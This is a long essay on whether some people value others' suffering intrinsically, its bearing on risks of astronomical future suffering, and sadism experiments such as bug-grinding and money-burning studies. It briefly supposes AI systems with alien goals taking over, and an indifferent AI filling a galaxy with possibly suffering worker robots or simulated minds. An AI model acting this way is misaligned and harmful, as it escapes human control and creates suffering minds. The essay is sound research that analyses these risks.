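# Do some people value inflicting suffering, and what would that mean for astronomical suffering?

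## What it means to value another's suffering

To value another's suffering is to want it for its own sake, the way most people want their children to be happy. Philosophers call this kind of wish an intrinsic preference. Psychologists have studied the wish to see others suffer mainly as sadism, and until fairly recently they looked for it mainly among criminals. Since the 2010s, a small group of writers on the long-term future has also written about it, because they worry that people with such wishes could one day control technology powerful enough to cause suffering on an unprecedented scale.

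People who want suffering and people who merely tolerate it can act alike, but they respond differently when circumstances change. A farmer who keeps hens in cramped cages to sell cheap eggs usually has no wish to hurt them. If he could make the same eggs for less money without hens, he would probably do it. A man who torments animals because he wants them in pain has no reason to accept a substitute that spares them. David Althaus, in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, bases an argument about the far future partly on this difference. He argues that the more power agents have, the more their intrinsic preferences determine what the world contains. Indifference can still do harm. The cheaper method may come late or never, and as a commenter on Althaus's post pointed out, factory farming itself arrived as a technical improvement.

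### Suffering on an astronomical scale

These writers fear what is called an s-risk, short for suffering risk. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines it as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than all the human and animal suffering that has existed on Earth so far. Suffering on that scale is conceivable because future populations could be enormous. The paper cites published estimates that a single star could support 10<sup>25</sup> minds and that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. If one in a billion of the minds around one such star lived in misery, ten million billion minds would be suffering. These figures concern what might be possible and should not be read as forecasts.

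DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses a second definition, events that bring about suffering in "cosmically significant amounts". The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks*, the notes for a 2017 talk, explains that "significant" means significant relative to the suffering one expects in the future anyway. If the future will hold enormous amounts of suffering regardless, an event could cause more suffering than all of Earth's history and still add too little to the total to count under this definition. Sotala and Gloor's comparison with the past is easier to apply because it doesn't depend on a prediction.

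*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a by-product. The agent responsible either doesn't care about it or would prefer a painless alternative but isn't willing to make sacrifices for one. For example, an advanced AI system might study human psychology by running huge numbers of simulated minds that might be able to suffer. Factory farming also causes suffering as a by-product, but Baumann doesn't count it as an s-risk because its scale is several orders of magnitude too small. In an agential s-risk, somebody intends the harm, such as a sadist who can harm far more victims with new technology. A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent. An example would be wild animals suffering on many planets as they do on Earth. Baumann thinks natural s-risks are less worrying than the other kinds because nobody has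 observed life beyond Earth.

Baumann's agential category includes threats that one side in a war might make to bring about the worst outcome it can unless the other side yields. Someone who carries out such a threat intends the suffering but wants it only for what it will achieve. So some agential s-risks would remain even if nobody wanted suffering for its own sake.

### One beating, five motives

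Suppose a prison guard beats a prisoner. An onlooker can't tell from the blows and cries alone why the guard does it. At least five motives would produce the same scene, but we can distinguish them by asking what would make the guard stop.

The guard may be indifferent to the prisoner's suffering. The prisoner is lying across a doorway, the guard wants to get through, and kicking is the quickest way to move him. The kick would work just as well if the prisoner felt nothing, and the guard would use another door if there were one.

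Now suppose the guard hurts a prisoner to learn who dug the tunnel, or to deter other prisoners from digging. This is instrumental cruelty, or inflicting suffering as a means to an end. It can be worse for the victim than indifference, because the guard has a reason to cause pain. But he stops once he has the name, or once he finds that he can get it sooner by offering extra bread.

A man might torture a prisoner because he believes that the prisoner murdered a child and that murderers ought to suffer. He doesn't want a confession, and he would do the same even if it deterred nobody. This is a retributive preference. If he learned that he had the wrong man, he would no longer want to hurt him, and might be horrified at what he had done. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, also distinguish valuing harm to wrongdoers intrinsically from punishing them for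 instrumental reasons. They think that a preference for punishing some kinds of wrongdoing is ubiquitous in humans, while a general wish to do others great harm unconditionally is rare. This is a judgement from a short set of notes, and they don't support it with a count of people.

A guard with a sadistic preference wants the prisoner to suffer, usually because he enjoys it, so proof that the prisoner is innocent gives the guard no reason to stop beating him.

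Spite differs from valuing another's suffering, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the prisoner has vowed to stand until roll call is over, and the guard beats him to bring him down only because the prisoner wants to stand. If the prisoner fainted painlessly, the guard would have what he wanted. Macé and colleagues define spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. Their definition includes vengefulness and hatred of particular groups. In the narrower sense, which fits the roll call example, the only aim is to frustrate someone's preferences, whether or not anybody suffers. Thomason (2020), in *I'll Show You*, traces the idea to Aristotle, for whom the spiteful man blocks another's wishes without getting anything for himself.

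Thomason's own example of spite is milder. Animators at Warner Brothers made a Bugs Bunny cartoon about a bullfight because their producer, Eddie Selzer, had told them not to make cartoons about bullfights, and they delighted in his fuming. Their delight makes it harder to call this pure spite. In *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, Jim Buhler uses the term "spiteful sadism" for thwarting people because of the suffering it causes them, and he suspects that the vast majority of spiteful-looking acts among humans are of this type. He says people rarely violate another's wishes without caring about the reaction. If he is right, pure spite is mostly a theoretical possibility in humans, but it still matters when interpreting experiments that measure only whether people will take something away from a stranger.

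Real guards have mixed motives. A guard may want the name and also enjoy the cruelty used to get it. Baumann expects sadism, tribal hatred and retribution to overlap, and war to strengthen all of them. Evidence about a real case should therefore help us estimate how much of the cruelty would remain if the guard had nothing else to gain from it.

### Wanting suffering and enjoying it

*Understanding Sadism* (Buhler, 2025) defines sadism as "an intrinsic preference for there to be more suffering". The preference can hold in every context or only in some, such as when the person believes the victim deserves to suffer. Buhler's definition includes someone who deeply wants another person to suffer, tries to make it more likely, and finds it fair when it happens, but takes no pleasure in it. The term therefore covers both the sadistic guard and the retributive one. Buhler grants that there may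 be practical reasons to distinguish them, but uses one word because he is most concerned with any direct preference for suffering. There is still a good case for keeping two names, because the retributive guard, unlike the sadistic one, would let an innocent man go.

The definition also excludes much of what people ordinarily call sadistic. Buhler thinks a crowd at a bullfight could well cheer the bull's death because they lack empathy for it and enjoy an impressive spectacle, without wanting it to suffer. He criticizes some questionnaire items for the same reason, such as one about whether watching a fist-fight is exciting.

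Most psychologists define sadism in terms of pleasure. *Sadism* (Foulkes, 2019), a review of the research, describes it as the enjoyment of other people's pain or suffering, and *Sadism and Personality Disorders* (Lobbestael, Slaoui and Gollwitzer, 2023) as the enjoyment of inflicting harm. Foulkes reports that some researchers think sadistic people act cruelly either for pleasure or for dominance over others, but she prefers to define sadism by enjoyment alone, for three reasons. Every definition in the literature mentions pleasure, while only some mention power. Research on the "dark tetrad" (psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism) identifies sadism by the enjoyment of cruelty. And a person who says he wanted power may have wanted it because he enjoys it, so pleasure could still be the ultimate motive.

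That last reason may be adequate for psychology, but it obscures a distinction that matters for s-risks. If the guard enjoys power, the prisoner's submission pleases him, and he could get that pleasure without hurting anyone if the prisoner submitted immediately. A guard who enjoys the pain itself also acts for pleasure, but he wants the prisoner to suffer, so submission alone wouldn't satisfy him. Baumeister and Campbell (1999), in *The Intrinsic Appeal of Evil*, allow for this distinction by separating sadism from two other satisfactions that people find in violence: a thrill that relieves boredom, and retaliation against someone who has wounded their self-regard.

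Foulkes doubts that anyone can, in practice, tell a desire for power from a desire for another's pain. Writing about sexual sadism, she points out that the victim's distress in a violent sexual crime also shows the offender that he has control. It may not be possible, or even meaningful, to say whether the distress or the control arouses him. The same problem arises with the prisoner's cry, which the guard hears as a sign of both pain and defeat. The question is probably especially hard to settle in prisons and camps, where one side has nearly total control all the time.

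A person can also enjoy what looks like suffering without wanting anyone to suffer. Suppose a perfect actor, who screams convincingly but feels nothing, replaced the prisoner, and the guard knew it. A guard who enjoyed this just as much would need only a show of pain, while one whose enjoyment was spoiled would want the pain to be real. As long as only real victims are available, a definition based on pleasure will tend to put both guards in the same class, while Buhler's includes only the second. The difference could matter a lot in a technologically advanced future, because convincing fictions can be made cheaply and, as Baumann notes of today's violent games and films, they have no victims.

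### Four tests for the evidence

Nobody can observe an intrinsic preference directly. What an experiment or a historical record can do is meet, or fail to meet, four tests:

1. The person pays a cost to cause the suffering.
2. He gains nothing else by it.
3. He cares that the victim feels it.
4. He still endorses the wish after reflection.

Spending money or effort, or taking risks, to make someone suffer shows that the wish to do so has some strength. People who score high on sadism are "willing to expend extra effort to make someone else suffer", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others' Pain*, a summary of two laboratory studies. But extra effort doesn't identify the motive by itself, since an interrogator will also make that effort to get a name. Accepting a loss to hurt someone isn't unique to sadism either. According to Literary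 Hub's *On Spite*, the psychologist David Marcus considers harm to oneself part of the definition of a spiteful act.

This is why the person must get nothing else out of it, a requirement that many real cases can't clearly meet. A guard who beats prisoners may win praise from his superiors or standing among his colleagues, or just relieve his boredom. An experimenter can remove some of these rewards by making the act anonymous and the victim a stranger, but a historian studying past events can't. Buhler suggests, as a case from ordinary life, bullying that affects nobody's social status, such as between siblings at home. Even there, the bully may gain dominance over the sibling. The sadist's own pleasure in the suffering shouldn't count as a separate gain, because then no one who enjoyed cruelty could meet the requirement.

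A person who wishes for suffering cares that the victim feels it, unlike someone who is purely spiteful or indifferent. Buhler argues that a sadist must understand that the target is suffering and value that specifically, so he doubts that a cat playing with a bird qualifies. He writes that a person who wants suffering will tend to want to witness it, or to be certain in some other way that it happened, and will lose interest in targets that he believes can't feel. Aristotle's *Rhetoric* similarly contrasts the angry man, who wants his victims to feel, with the hater, who "does not mind whether they feel or not". Someone full of hatred may be content for his enemies to vanish. A massacre can therefore be weaker evidence of a wish for suffering than one slow humiliation, even though the massacre is a much greater crime. An interrogator also cares that his prisoner feels the suffering, because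 his method depends on it, so the evidence has to rule out other gains too.

Reflection means revising one's values with more information, time and argument. People do cruel things in rage or fear and regret them afterwards. A wish that someone would be glad to lose is unlikely to shape the far future, because they might well get rid of it once they had the means. Althaus observes that some people with elevated malevolent traits would change their malevolent urges if they could, while others stand by them and regard empathy as weakness. He says he doesn't know how many people are in each group. Correcting a factual mistake may be enough to end a retributive wish, as when the guard learns that he has the wrong man. But if the prisoner did murder the child, the wish will last as long as the guard believes that murderers ought to suffer.

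## The argument that a rare wish to harm could matter on a vast scale

A guard who wants his prisoners to suffer can reach only the people in his own cells. David Althaus worries about people who have the same wish and vastly more power. His argument takes up a few paragraphs of *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, and he doesn't lay it out formally, but it comes to this:

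1. Some people value the suffering of others for its own sake, because they enjoy it or because they think the victims deserve it.
2. Some of these people will gain power.
3. With advanced technology, what happens in the world will follow the intentions of powerful people much more closely than it does today.
4. Nobody will stop the people who value suffering from acting on their wish, and they won't give it up themselves.
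5. So they will produce suffering deliberately, and on an enormous scale.

All four premises are empirical. Psychologists and historians can look for evidence that people value suffering, but the other three premises are forecasts that nobody can check yet. The argument requires no moral view, though deciding how much its conclusion should worry us does.

The premise about technology is probably the least controversial. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz reached a far more hopeful conclusion than Althaus, but they too expect future people to have very powerful tools for shaping the world to their liking. They admit that today's economic and political systems often fail to produce what individuals want, but think people will get better at making them do so. If they are right, the wishes of the people who have these tools will matter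 a great deal.

To get from "some people" to "an enormous scale", Althaus needs such people to control a lot of resources, to use a good part of them to cause suffering, and to keep wanting more of it after a few enemies have suffered. Otherwise, a single sadist with a private island could make the premises more or less true without causing suffering on an astronomical scale.

Althaus offers three comparisons: concentration camps, the Gulag and hell. Historians can examine why people suffered in the camps and the Gulag. Nobody has built a hell, but Althaus includes it because eminent Christian theologians approved of it. Jonathan Edwards wrote that "the sight of hell torments will exalt the happiness of the saints forever", and Althaus quotes Thomas Aquinas and Samuel Hopkins to similar effect. This is decent evidence that intelligent people can calmly endorse endless suffering, but much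 weaker evidence that they would spend resources to create it. Edwards expected God to create the suffering he described, so he never had to decide whether to use resources for that or for something else.

Althaus thinks fanatics may be an even bigger worry than sadists. A fanatic who believes that wrongdoers ought to suffer terribly, and that everyone outside his movement is a wrongdoer, would think most of humanity deserves that suffering.

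Althaus also responds to people who think that "aligned" AI, meaning AI that does what humans want, would be enough to secure a good future. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who said in a podcast interview that he would find a world of very capable AI systems doing exactly what people want "very scary". According to Karnofsky, some people intend to do nasty things, and we have no reason to assume that a head of state with terrible values would become nice after gaining wealth or power. Others would want an AI system to promote their religion and never question it. If Karnofsky is right, making AI systems fully obedient would not weaken Althaus's argument.

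### Trading with people who want suffering

Althaus has another reason to worry more about people who want suffering than about people who merely tolerate it. Altruists could pay those who tolerate it to cause less.

Suppose a company can train its AI systems by two methods. One costs 100 and makes the systems suffer, if they can suffer. The other costs 101 and causes hardly any suffering. The owner cares only about money, so she would switch to the second method if an altruist offered her 2, and both of them would be better off. Althaus describes this kind of trade when he says that selfish people might accept slightly less efficient training methods in return for some of the altruists' resources. The price depends on the difference in cost between the two methods, so it doesn't go up if the cheaper one turns out to cause a thousand times more suffering than anyone thought.

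If the owner instead chose the cheap method because he wants the systems to suffer, the other method would give him none of what he wants. Altruists would then have to compensate him for the full value he places on the suffering.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the difference with conservationists, who want ecosystems to survive, and people who worry about wild animals, who want the animals not to suffer. The two groups may disagree bitterly about whether to cut down a forest. But their goals aren't opposites, and with good enough technology they could have a forest whose animals don't suffer. No forest would satisfy both a person who wants the animals to suffer and a person who wants them not to.

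A deal with a sadist would be harder, but not impossible, because most sadists presumably want other things too. Take a man with 100 units of resources who would spend 90 on comfort and 10 on making people suffer. Altruists might offer him 15 more on condition that he hurts nobody, and he might well prefer 115 units of comfort. The deal fails if he already has all the comfort he wants, because extra resources are then useful to him only for causing suffering. Somebody would also have to enforce the deal. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for the research organisation Forethought, raises the possibility that superintelligent AI could make iron-clad contracts feasible.

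These payments also reward people for wanting suffering, or for pretending to. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares about animals, and Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. She isn't a sadist and makes the threat only because Bob cares. Whether or not he pays, he'll probably think the world would have been better without her. If altruists had a reputation for buying off sadists, they could expect threats from many people like Alice. Althaus seems right that people who want suffering are harder to trade with, but the bad incentives may be a more serious obstacle than the price.

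### Multiplying small numbers

How much suffering should we expect from a rare wish? A crude way to estimate it is to multiply four quantities:

**expected intended harm = *p* × *f* × *s* × *k***

Here *p* is the chance that people who value suffering gain and keep control of resources, and *f* is the share of all resources they would then control. They would spend a fraction *s* of that share on causing suffering, and each unit spent would produce an amount *k* of suffering.

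Suppose *p* is 5%, *f* is 1% and *s* is 10%. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them. Their product is 0.005%, so on average five units in every 100,000 would go towards causing suffering for its own sake. On Sotala and Gloor's figure of 10<sup>25</sup> minds around a single star, even that small share comes to 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> minds, or five hundred billion billion.

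By-product suffering can be put in the same terms. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) describes an indifferent AI system that takes over much of a galaxy and fills it with, for example, fleets of worker robots. Even if the robots could suffer, the system would create them for the slightest advantage. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 0.01% of all resources end up causing suffering this way:

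| | Intended suffering | By-product suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 5% | 50% |
| Share of all resources involved if it does | 0.1% (1% × 10%) | 0.01% |
| Expected share of all resources | 0.005% | 0.005% |

With these inputs, intended suffering is ten times less likely but takes up ten times the resources when it happens. The expected shares of resources are therefore equal, and which kind of suffering is greater in expectation depends on *k*. If a unit of resources causes 100 times as much suffering when someone uses it to cause suffering, expected intended suffering is 100 times greater. The two would then be equal if the chance *p* were 0.05% instead of 5%.

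Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect *k* to be much higher for intended suffering, because people who create a mind to make it suffer will design it for that, while any suffering in a mind created to do a job is incidental. They think that minds designed for intense experience might be orders of magnitude more efficient at producing it than the human body is. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, only a fraction of that supports conscious experience, and only a fraction of that supports experiences at their most intense. Brauner and Grosse-Holz don't put numbers on the last two fractions, but if they were, say, a tenth and a hundredth, only one part in 5,000 of the body's energy would go into peak experience.

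But real sadists and avengers may not want suffering produced so efficiently. The guard wants *this* prisoner to suffer, and he wants to be there. A man who believes in retribution wants murderers to suffer, perhaps only in proportion to their crimes. Neither would have much use for an anonymous mind designed to be miserable. *k* becomes enormous only if people want as much suffering as possible and don't much care whose it is. That's a much odder wish than the guard's, and experiments in which people hurt a stranger for no gain wouldn't show that anyone has it.

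The share *s* is uncertain because it may change as people get richer. Forethought argues that people with immense resources will spend most of them on whichever of their wants is slowest to be satisfied. Suppose a man's satisfaction from spending *c* on comfort and *x* on causing suffering is 90 ln(*c*) + *x*. An extra unit spent on comfort is worth 90/*c* to him, and an extra unit spent on suffering is always worth 1, so he spends his first 90 units on comfort and the rest on suffering. With 100 units, *s* is 10%. With 9,000 units and the same preferences, *s* is 99%.

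If he only wants one particular enemy to suffer, and that takes 10 units, *s* falls instead, from 10% to about 0.1% as his fortune grows from 100 to 9,000. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether a few victims would satisfy him.

So far, spending doesn't seem to follow wealth this closely. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires have about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion, or roughly 6% of that income. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention this as weak evidence that greater wealth won't make people much more altruistic. It's presumably also weak evidence that greater wealth won't make people spend much more on cruelty, since the very rich seem to use their money for other things.

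Multiplying averages can also mislead. Suppose that two kinds of regime are equally likely. One controls 1.9% of all resources and uses 19% of its share to cause suffering, and the other controls 0.1% and uses 1% of its share that way. The averages are still 1% and 10%, which multiply to 0.1%, but on average 0.18% of all resources goes to causing suffering. If the most cruel people are also the best at seizing power, multiplying the averages gives too low an estimate.

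The 5% for *p* could easily be much too high. Buhler thinks the subject deserves research, but he writes in *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* that by default it seems very unlikely that any agent would ever sadistically create suffering on an astronomical scale, even under his wide definition of sadism, which includes retribution. How such people might win and keep power is a large question in itself, and until someone answers it, the formula is mainly useful for showing which inputs matter.

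### The case for expecting good intentions

The optimists observe that people often help strangers just because they want them to be well, and much more rarely hurt strangers just because they want them to suffer. If this remains true, they argue, powerful people will mostly aim at good things, and the technology that worries Althaus will help them succeed.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare the wishes of future agents, meaning whoever or whatever shapes the future, with the wishes we would have after long reflection. They call future wishes "parallel" if they agree with ours, "anti-parallel" if they value exactly what we disvalue, and "orthogonal" if they concern things we're neutral about. Agents who care about moral reflection will probably be smarter and better informed than we are, with more time to think, so Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect their wishes to be closer to parallel than anti-parallel.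 But values might drift at random, or AI systems with alien goals might take over. In those cases Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect orthogonal wishes, because there are vastly many things to want and very few of them are the exact opposite of what we want. For example, an AI system that wants only to make paperclips, which humans are neutral about, has no particular aversion to flourishing lives.

This is a good argument about random drift, but it's less convincing about wishes that grow out of human ones. A man who wants murderers to suffer cares about suffering because humans do, and in some cases he wants more of it. Human psychology makes this sort of wish far more common than it would be if wishes were chosen at random from everything one could possibly want.

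Brauner and Grosse-Holz discuss sadistic, hateful and vengeful people in an appendix. They argue that most people would like all humans or animals to be happy, other things being equal, and that fewer have such a general wish for suffering. They add that societies have rules against hurting people but not against helping them. If 5% of a society wanted to make some powerless group suffer and 95% opposed it, fewer than 5% would actually do it. They can easily name government budgets that exist to help people. They find it harder to name any that clearly exist to harm people, though they count at least part of military spending. They admit that this is hard to quantify.

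Retribution doesn't fit this picture well. The same governments that forbid people to hurt each other also punish those who do, and some citizens support the punishment because they think criminals deserve to suffer. Macé and colleagues thought that a preference for punishing some kinds of wrongdoing is ubiquitous in humans. So the appendix is a better argument that sadism is rare than that people rarely want suffering. The point about laws also assumes that the 95% are in charge. It addresses the premise that nobody will stop the people who value suffering, but it doesn't apply to a country run by the 5%.

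MacAskill made a similar argument in *What We Owe the Future*, his 2022 book on why people should care about the very long term. What he calls the key argument for optimism, quoted in Persson and Savulescu's *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024), is that "people sometimes produce good things just because the things are good" but rarely produce bad things just because they are bad. He thinks that even the worst atrocities have typically been a means to something else or a side effect. He doesn't see sadistic acts as a clear exception, because the perpetrators may have acted partly to keep power and signal status. He concludes that something like the best possible future is much more likely than something like the worst.

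Even if MacAskill is right that people rarely produce bad things because they are bad, fanatics could still fill the future with suffering while trying to do the right thing. Someone who tortures heretics because he thinks they deserve it believes he is doing good, so MacAskill's claim doesn't cover him. To rule out such a future, MacAskill would need to claim that people rarely want *suffering* for its own sake, and the evidence for that is probably weaker.

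Persson and Savulescu accept MacAskill's asymmetry but reject his optimism, because it's easier to harm people than to benefit them. Anyone with a car in a crowded city could kill or injure many people today, but hardly anyone could save as many. Bodies and ecosystems need many parts to work together, so damage to one part can wreck the whole. They think people may therefore bring about a terrible future by mistake, or while pursuing smaller benefits for themselves and those close to them. Neither requires anyone to be a sadist, but most of their examples are of war and collapse, which may leave very few people alive. That would be a catastrophe, but astronomical suffering requires enormous numbers of minds to exist and go on suffering.

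By 2025 MacAskill was relying much less on good motives. In *Convergence and Compromise*, part of the *Better Futures* series, he and Moorhouse doubt that most people will ever aim at what is good as such, even with superintelligent advisers. They place more hope in a minority who do, and who can bargain with everyone else. For example, if most people cared little about digital minds but could treat them well at low cost, the few who cared could pay the others to do so. MacAskill had earlier thought the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it might be. The new arguments moved him closer to 10%, and he later settled on 5–10%.

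This more careful optimism depends on trade, which Althaus expects to go badly with people who want suffering. MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that concentrated power would make a very good outcome less likely, because a small ruling group might not include anyone with the right values. Threats could do even more damage. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a short summary of the essay, warns that if nobody prevents threats, the future could be "worse than nothing". A world with many independent powers and a reliable ban on threats might be safe enough even with some sadists in it, but a world ruled by one sadist or fanatic wouldn't be, since he'd have little reason to bargain with anyone.

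### DiGiovanni's reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz

DiGiovanni published a long critique of Brauner and Grosse-Holz in 2021. In part of it, he defends ethical views on which no amount of happiness can make up for sufficiently extreme suffering, so a future could be overwhelmingly happy and still be bad on balance. His empirical objections don't depend on those views.

He doesn't think we can conclude that the future will be good, though he accepts that future people will probably know more than we do and that this is a reason to expect them to do better than we would. Any civilisation that lasts is likely to contain people who favour existence and want to spread life, because people without those views tend to leave fewer successors. They might share most of our values and still cause a great deal of suffering as they settle other galaxies. Someone in 1921 who trusted in moral progress wouldn't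 have predicted how much suffering humans would soon cause on factory farms.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also discuss whether competition will eliminate altruism. They find some hope in an argument they credit to Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, that in the long run selection favours patient people over selfish ones. A patient altruist will gather resources now to do more good later. DiGiovanni replies that a sadist can be patient too, as could a megalomaniac dictator who expected technology to extend his life indefinitely. He grants that people who care about the distant future today tend to be altruistic, which is some reason to hope that patience and altruism will go together.

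DiGiovanni also argues that bad outcomes are simpler than good ones. Many people who think about the long term believe that a really good future needs a combination of things, such as freedom, friendship and knowledge as well as pleasure. He borrows two imaginary worlds from the philosopher Thomas Hurka. A world of only intense, mindless pleasure may be good but surely isn't very good, while a world of only intense pain is terrible. If that's right, people who aim at good need far more resources to get the same amount of value, and a small group who aim at suffering could undo a lot of their work. Anyone who thinks that pleasure alone makes a future good can reject this argument, and a classical utilitarian probably would.

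The two sides come closest to a direct numerical disagreement in a footnote. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate whether humanity would relieve more suffering in the universe than it adds. They guess that there is a 20% chance that the universe already contains beings or things we would care about after learning more, and that in that case future agents would spend 25% of their altruistic resources on reducing what is bad about their situation. They also guess that future agents will spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on "anti-altruistic" ones. Of the resources spent on either kind of aim, about 2.5% would then create new harm and about 5% (20% × 25% × 97.5%) would relieve existing harm, so on these guesses humanity would do about twice as much good as damage.

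DiGiovanni accepts the other guesses for the sake of argument but thinks that 10 to 1 is the most anyone should assume. At that ratio, 10% goes to creating harm and 4.5% to relieving it, so humanity makes things worse. The conclusion reverses at about 20 to 1, and no one has data that could distinguish 10 to 1 from 40 to 1. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call their own inputs wild guesses.

Someone could accept the optimists' guess of 40 to 1 in full and still think that intended harm would be enormous, though much smaller than intended good. Suppose only 1% of all resources went to altruistic and anti-altruistic aims together. Anti-altruists would then spend about 0.025% of everything, five times the share in the illustration above. "Anti-altruistic" is a broader category than wanting suffering, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

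### What each side needs from the evidence

Althaus's argument doesn't depend on whether the future will hold more happiness than suffering. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, an event that creates 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy beings counts as an s-risk even if the future already holds 10<sup>35</sup> happy ones, or ten billion for every unhappy one. The organisation expects more happiness than suffering, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. But it thinks the million-to-one ratio that some prominent effective altruists had suggested in conversation is far too confident.

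The future could be good on balance even if some people are sadists. It's enough that people who want others to do well spend far more resources on their aims than everyone else does, and that the by-products of their projects aren't too awful. But an optimist who also wants to show that intended suffering isn't worth worrying about must show that the wish to harm is extremely weak, soon satisfied, or confined to people who will never control much.

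DiGiovanni's evidence mostly concerns suffering caused as a by-product of other aims. If future people are as careless about digital minds as we are about chickens, he will have been right to doubt Brauner and Grosse-Holz, but we will have learned very little about whether Althaus was right.

Althaus doesn't need the wish to harm to be common, but he does need it to persist after some harm has been done. Evidence that met all four tests for an intrinsic preference would support his first premise, but it wouldn't show what the same people would do with a million times the resources. Someone who pays a dollar to hurt one stranger may not want to hurt another. It would be much more worrying if he paid again to hurt the second stranger and the hundredth.

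The historical record can help test MacAskill's claim that atrocities are usually a means to other ends or a side effect. If he's right, cruelty in places like the camps should mostly have stopped when it no longer helped the perpetrators win a war, extract labour or keep control. If Althaus is right, some perpetrators should have continued even at the expense of those goals.

Much also depends on how many people want wrongdoers to suffer even when the punishment deters nobody. If very few do, intended suffering on a vast scale would require a sadist in power, but if most do, a ruler might only need to persuade them that his enemies deserve to suffer.

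## Experiments on harming others for no gain

Ethics committees would not let psychologists have volunteers seriously hurt someone, so experimenters instead offer people a chance to do something small and nasty to a stranger, or an insect, that has done nothing to provoke them. They try to remove every reason for doing it other than the harm itself, and see who does it anyway.

### Insects and noise blasts

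Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, told 71 psychology students that the study was about tolerance for challenging jobs. Each student had to choose one of four: killing pill bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring the pain of ice water. The bugs came in cups labelled with their names (Muffin, Ike and Tootsie). The killer's job was to drop them into a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching sound, force down the cover and grind them up. A hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades, so none were harmed.

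Nineteen students, about a quarter, chose to kill, and another 19 chose to help. The experimenters deliberately left out any neutral or pleasant job because most people would have taken it, so a student who hated cleaning toilets and didn't care about bugs might well have picked the grinder. The share who chose to kill therefore doesn't show how many students like killing things. Students who agreed more with statements like "Hurting people is exciting" were more likely to kill. The odds roughly doubled with each standard deviation of sadism, after allowing for gender, fear of bugs and the other three dark traits. But the estimate is very imprecise, and it was no longer statistically significant when the experimenters dropped gender and fear of bugs from the analysis.

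Among students with high sadism scores, those who killed bugs reported more pleasure than those who had chosen another job. Students who killed more bugs also reported more pleasure. Perhaps they killed more because they were enjoying it, but the killing may also have produced the enjoyment. Lobbestael and colleagues cite another study, in which experimenters told some participants to start by grinding one bug and others to start with five. Feelings changed more favourably among those told to start with five. So an experiment like this may partly create the enjoyment it is meant to detect.

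In their second experiment, Buckels and colleagues had another 71 students play a reaction-time game against a fictitious opponent. In each round both sides chose a noise level from 0 to 10, and the winner could blast the loser for up to five seconds. The opponent always chose 0, so the students had nothing to avenge. When blasting took no effort, students who scored high on either sadism or psychopathy gave stronger blasts.

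Some of the students had to count letters in a few paragraphs of nonsense text, an easy but very dull task, before they could blast their opponent. Buckels and colleagues conclude that only sadists were willing to work for the chance to hurt an innocent person. This finding is the basis for the claim that sadistic people will expend extra effort to make someone suffer, but it is weaker than the claim suggests. When the analysis included gender and the other dark traits, the link between sadism and working to hurt had a *p*-value of .08, above the usual cut-off of .05. Without gender, it was .14. The degrees of freedom also imply that the analysis covered only about 27 of the 39 students in this condition.

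*Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (Chester, DeWall and Enjaian, 2019) reports far more data, from eight studies with 2,255 people. Sadism predicted aggression against innocent targets as well as against people who had provoked the participant. Sadistic participants felt more pleasure during the aggression, and this depended on their believing that the target had suffered. This is much stronger evidence of a wish for suffering than a loud blast alone, which might come from a student who just likes pressing the button. However, the sadistic participants felt worse afterwards. It isn't clear what this would mean over a lifetime, since some people might give up a pleasure that later makes them feel worse, while others might seek more of it.

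Most later studies also find that sadism predicts an attraction to harm, but many of them involve no victim. In *Examining motivational profiles in the dark personality tetrad* (2025), participants could earn points by approaching unpleasant images. Those who scored high on sadism would do so for fewer points, even after the analysis controlled for the other dark traits. In *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy*, people responded to written stories about harm. Sadism scores correlated at about 0.4 with how willing people said they were to do something similar, but only at 0.13 to 0.24 with how good the stories made them feel. Both studies are weaker evidence than actual harm would be, because it is easy to look at a picture or say that one would hurt somebody.

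### Paying to destroy a stranger's money

Economists usually don't deceive the participants in their experiments, so the victims in their games are real people who lose real money. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) put people in groups of four, separated by screens, and had them gamble with an experimental currency. Two of the four got larger stakes in every round and then a bonus, only because their surnames came first in the alphabet, and everyone knew this. By the end the favoured players had about £11 on average and the others about £6. Each player could then pay to destroy, or "burn", the others' money, at 2p to 25p per pound burned. Burning earned them nothing, yet 62.5% of players in the main sessions did it, and the average player lost almost half of their earnings. Excluding people who seemed to have misunderstood the rules made hardly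 any difference.

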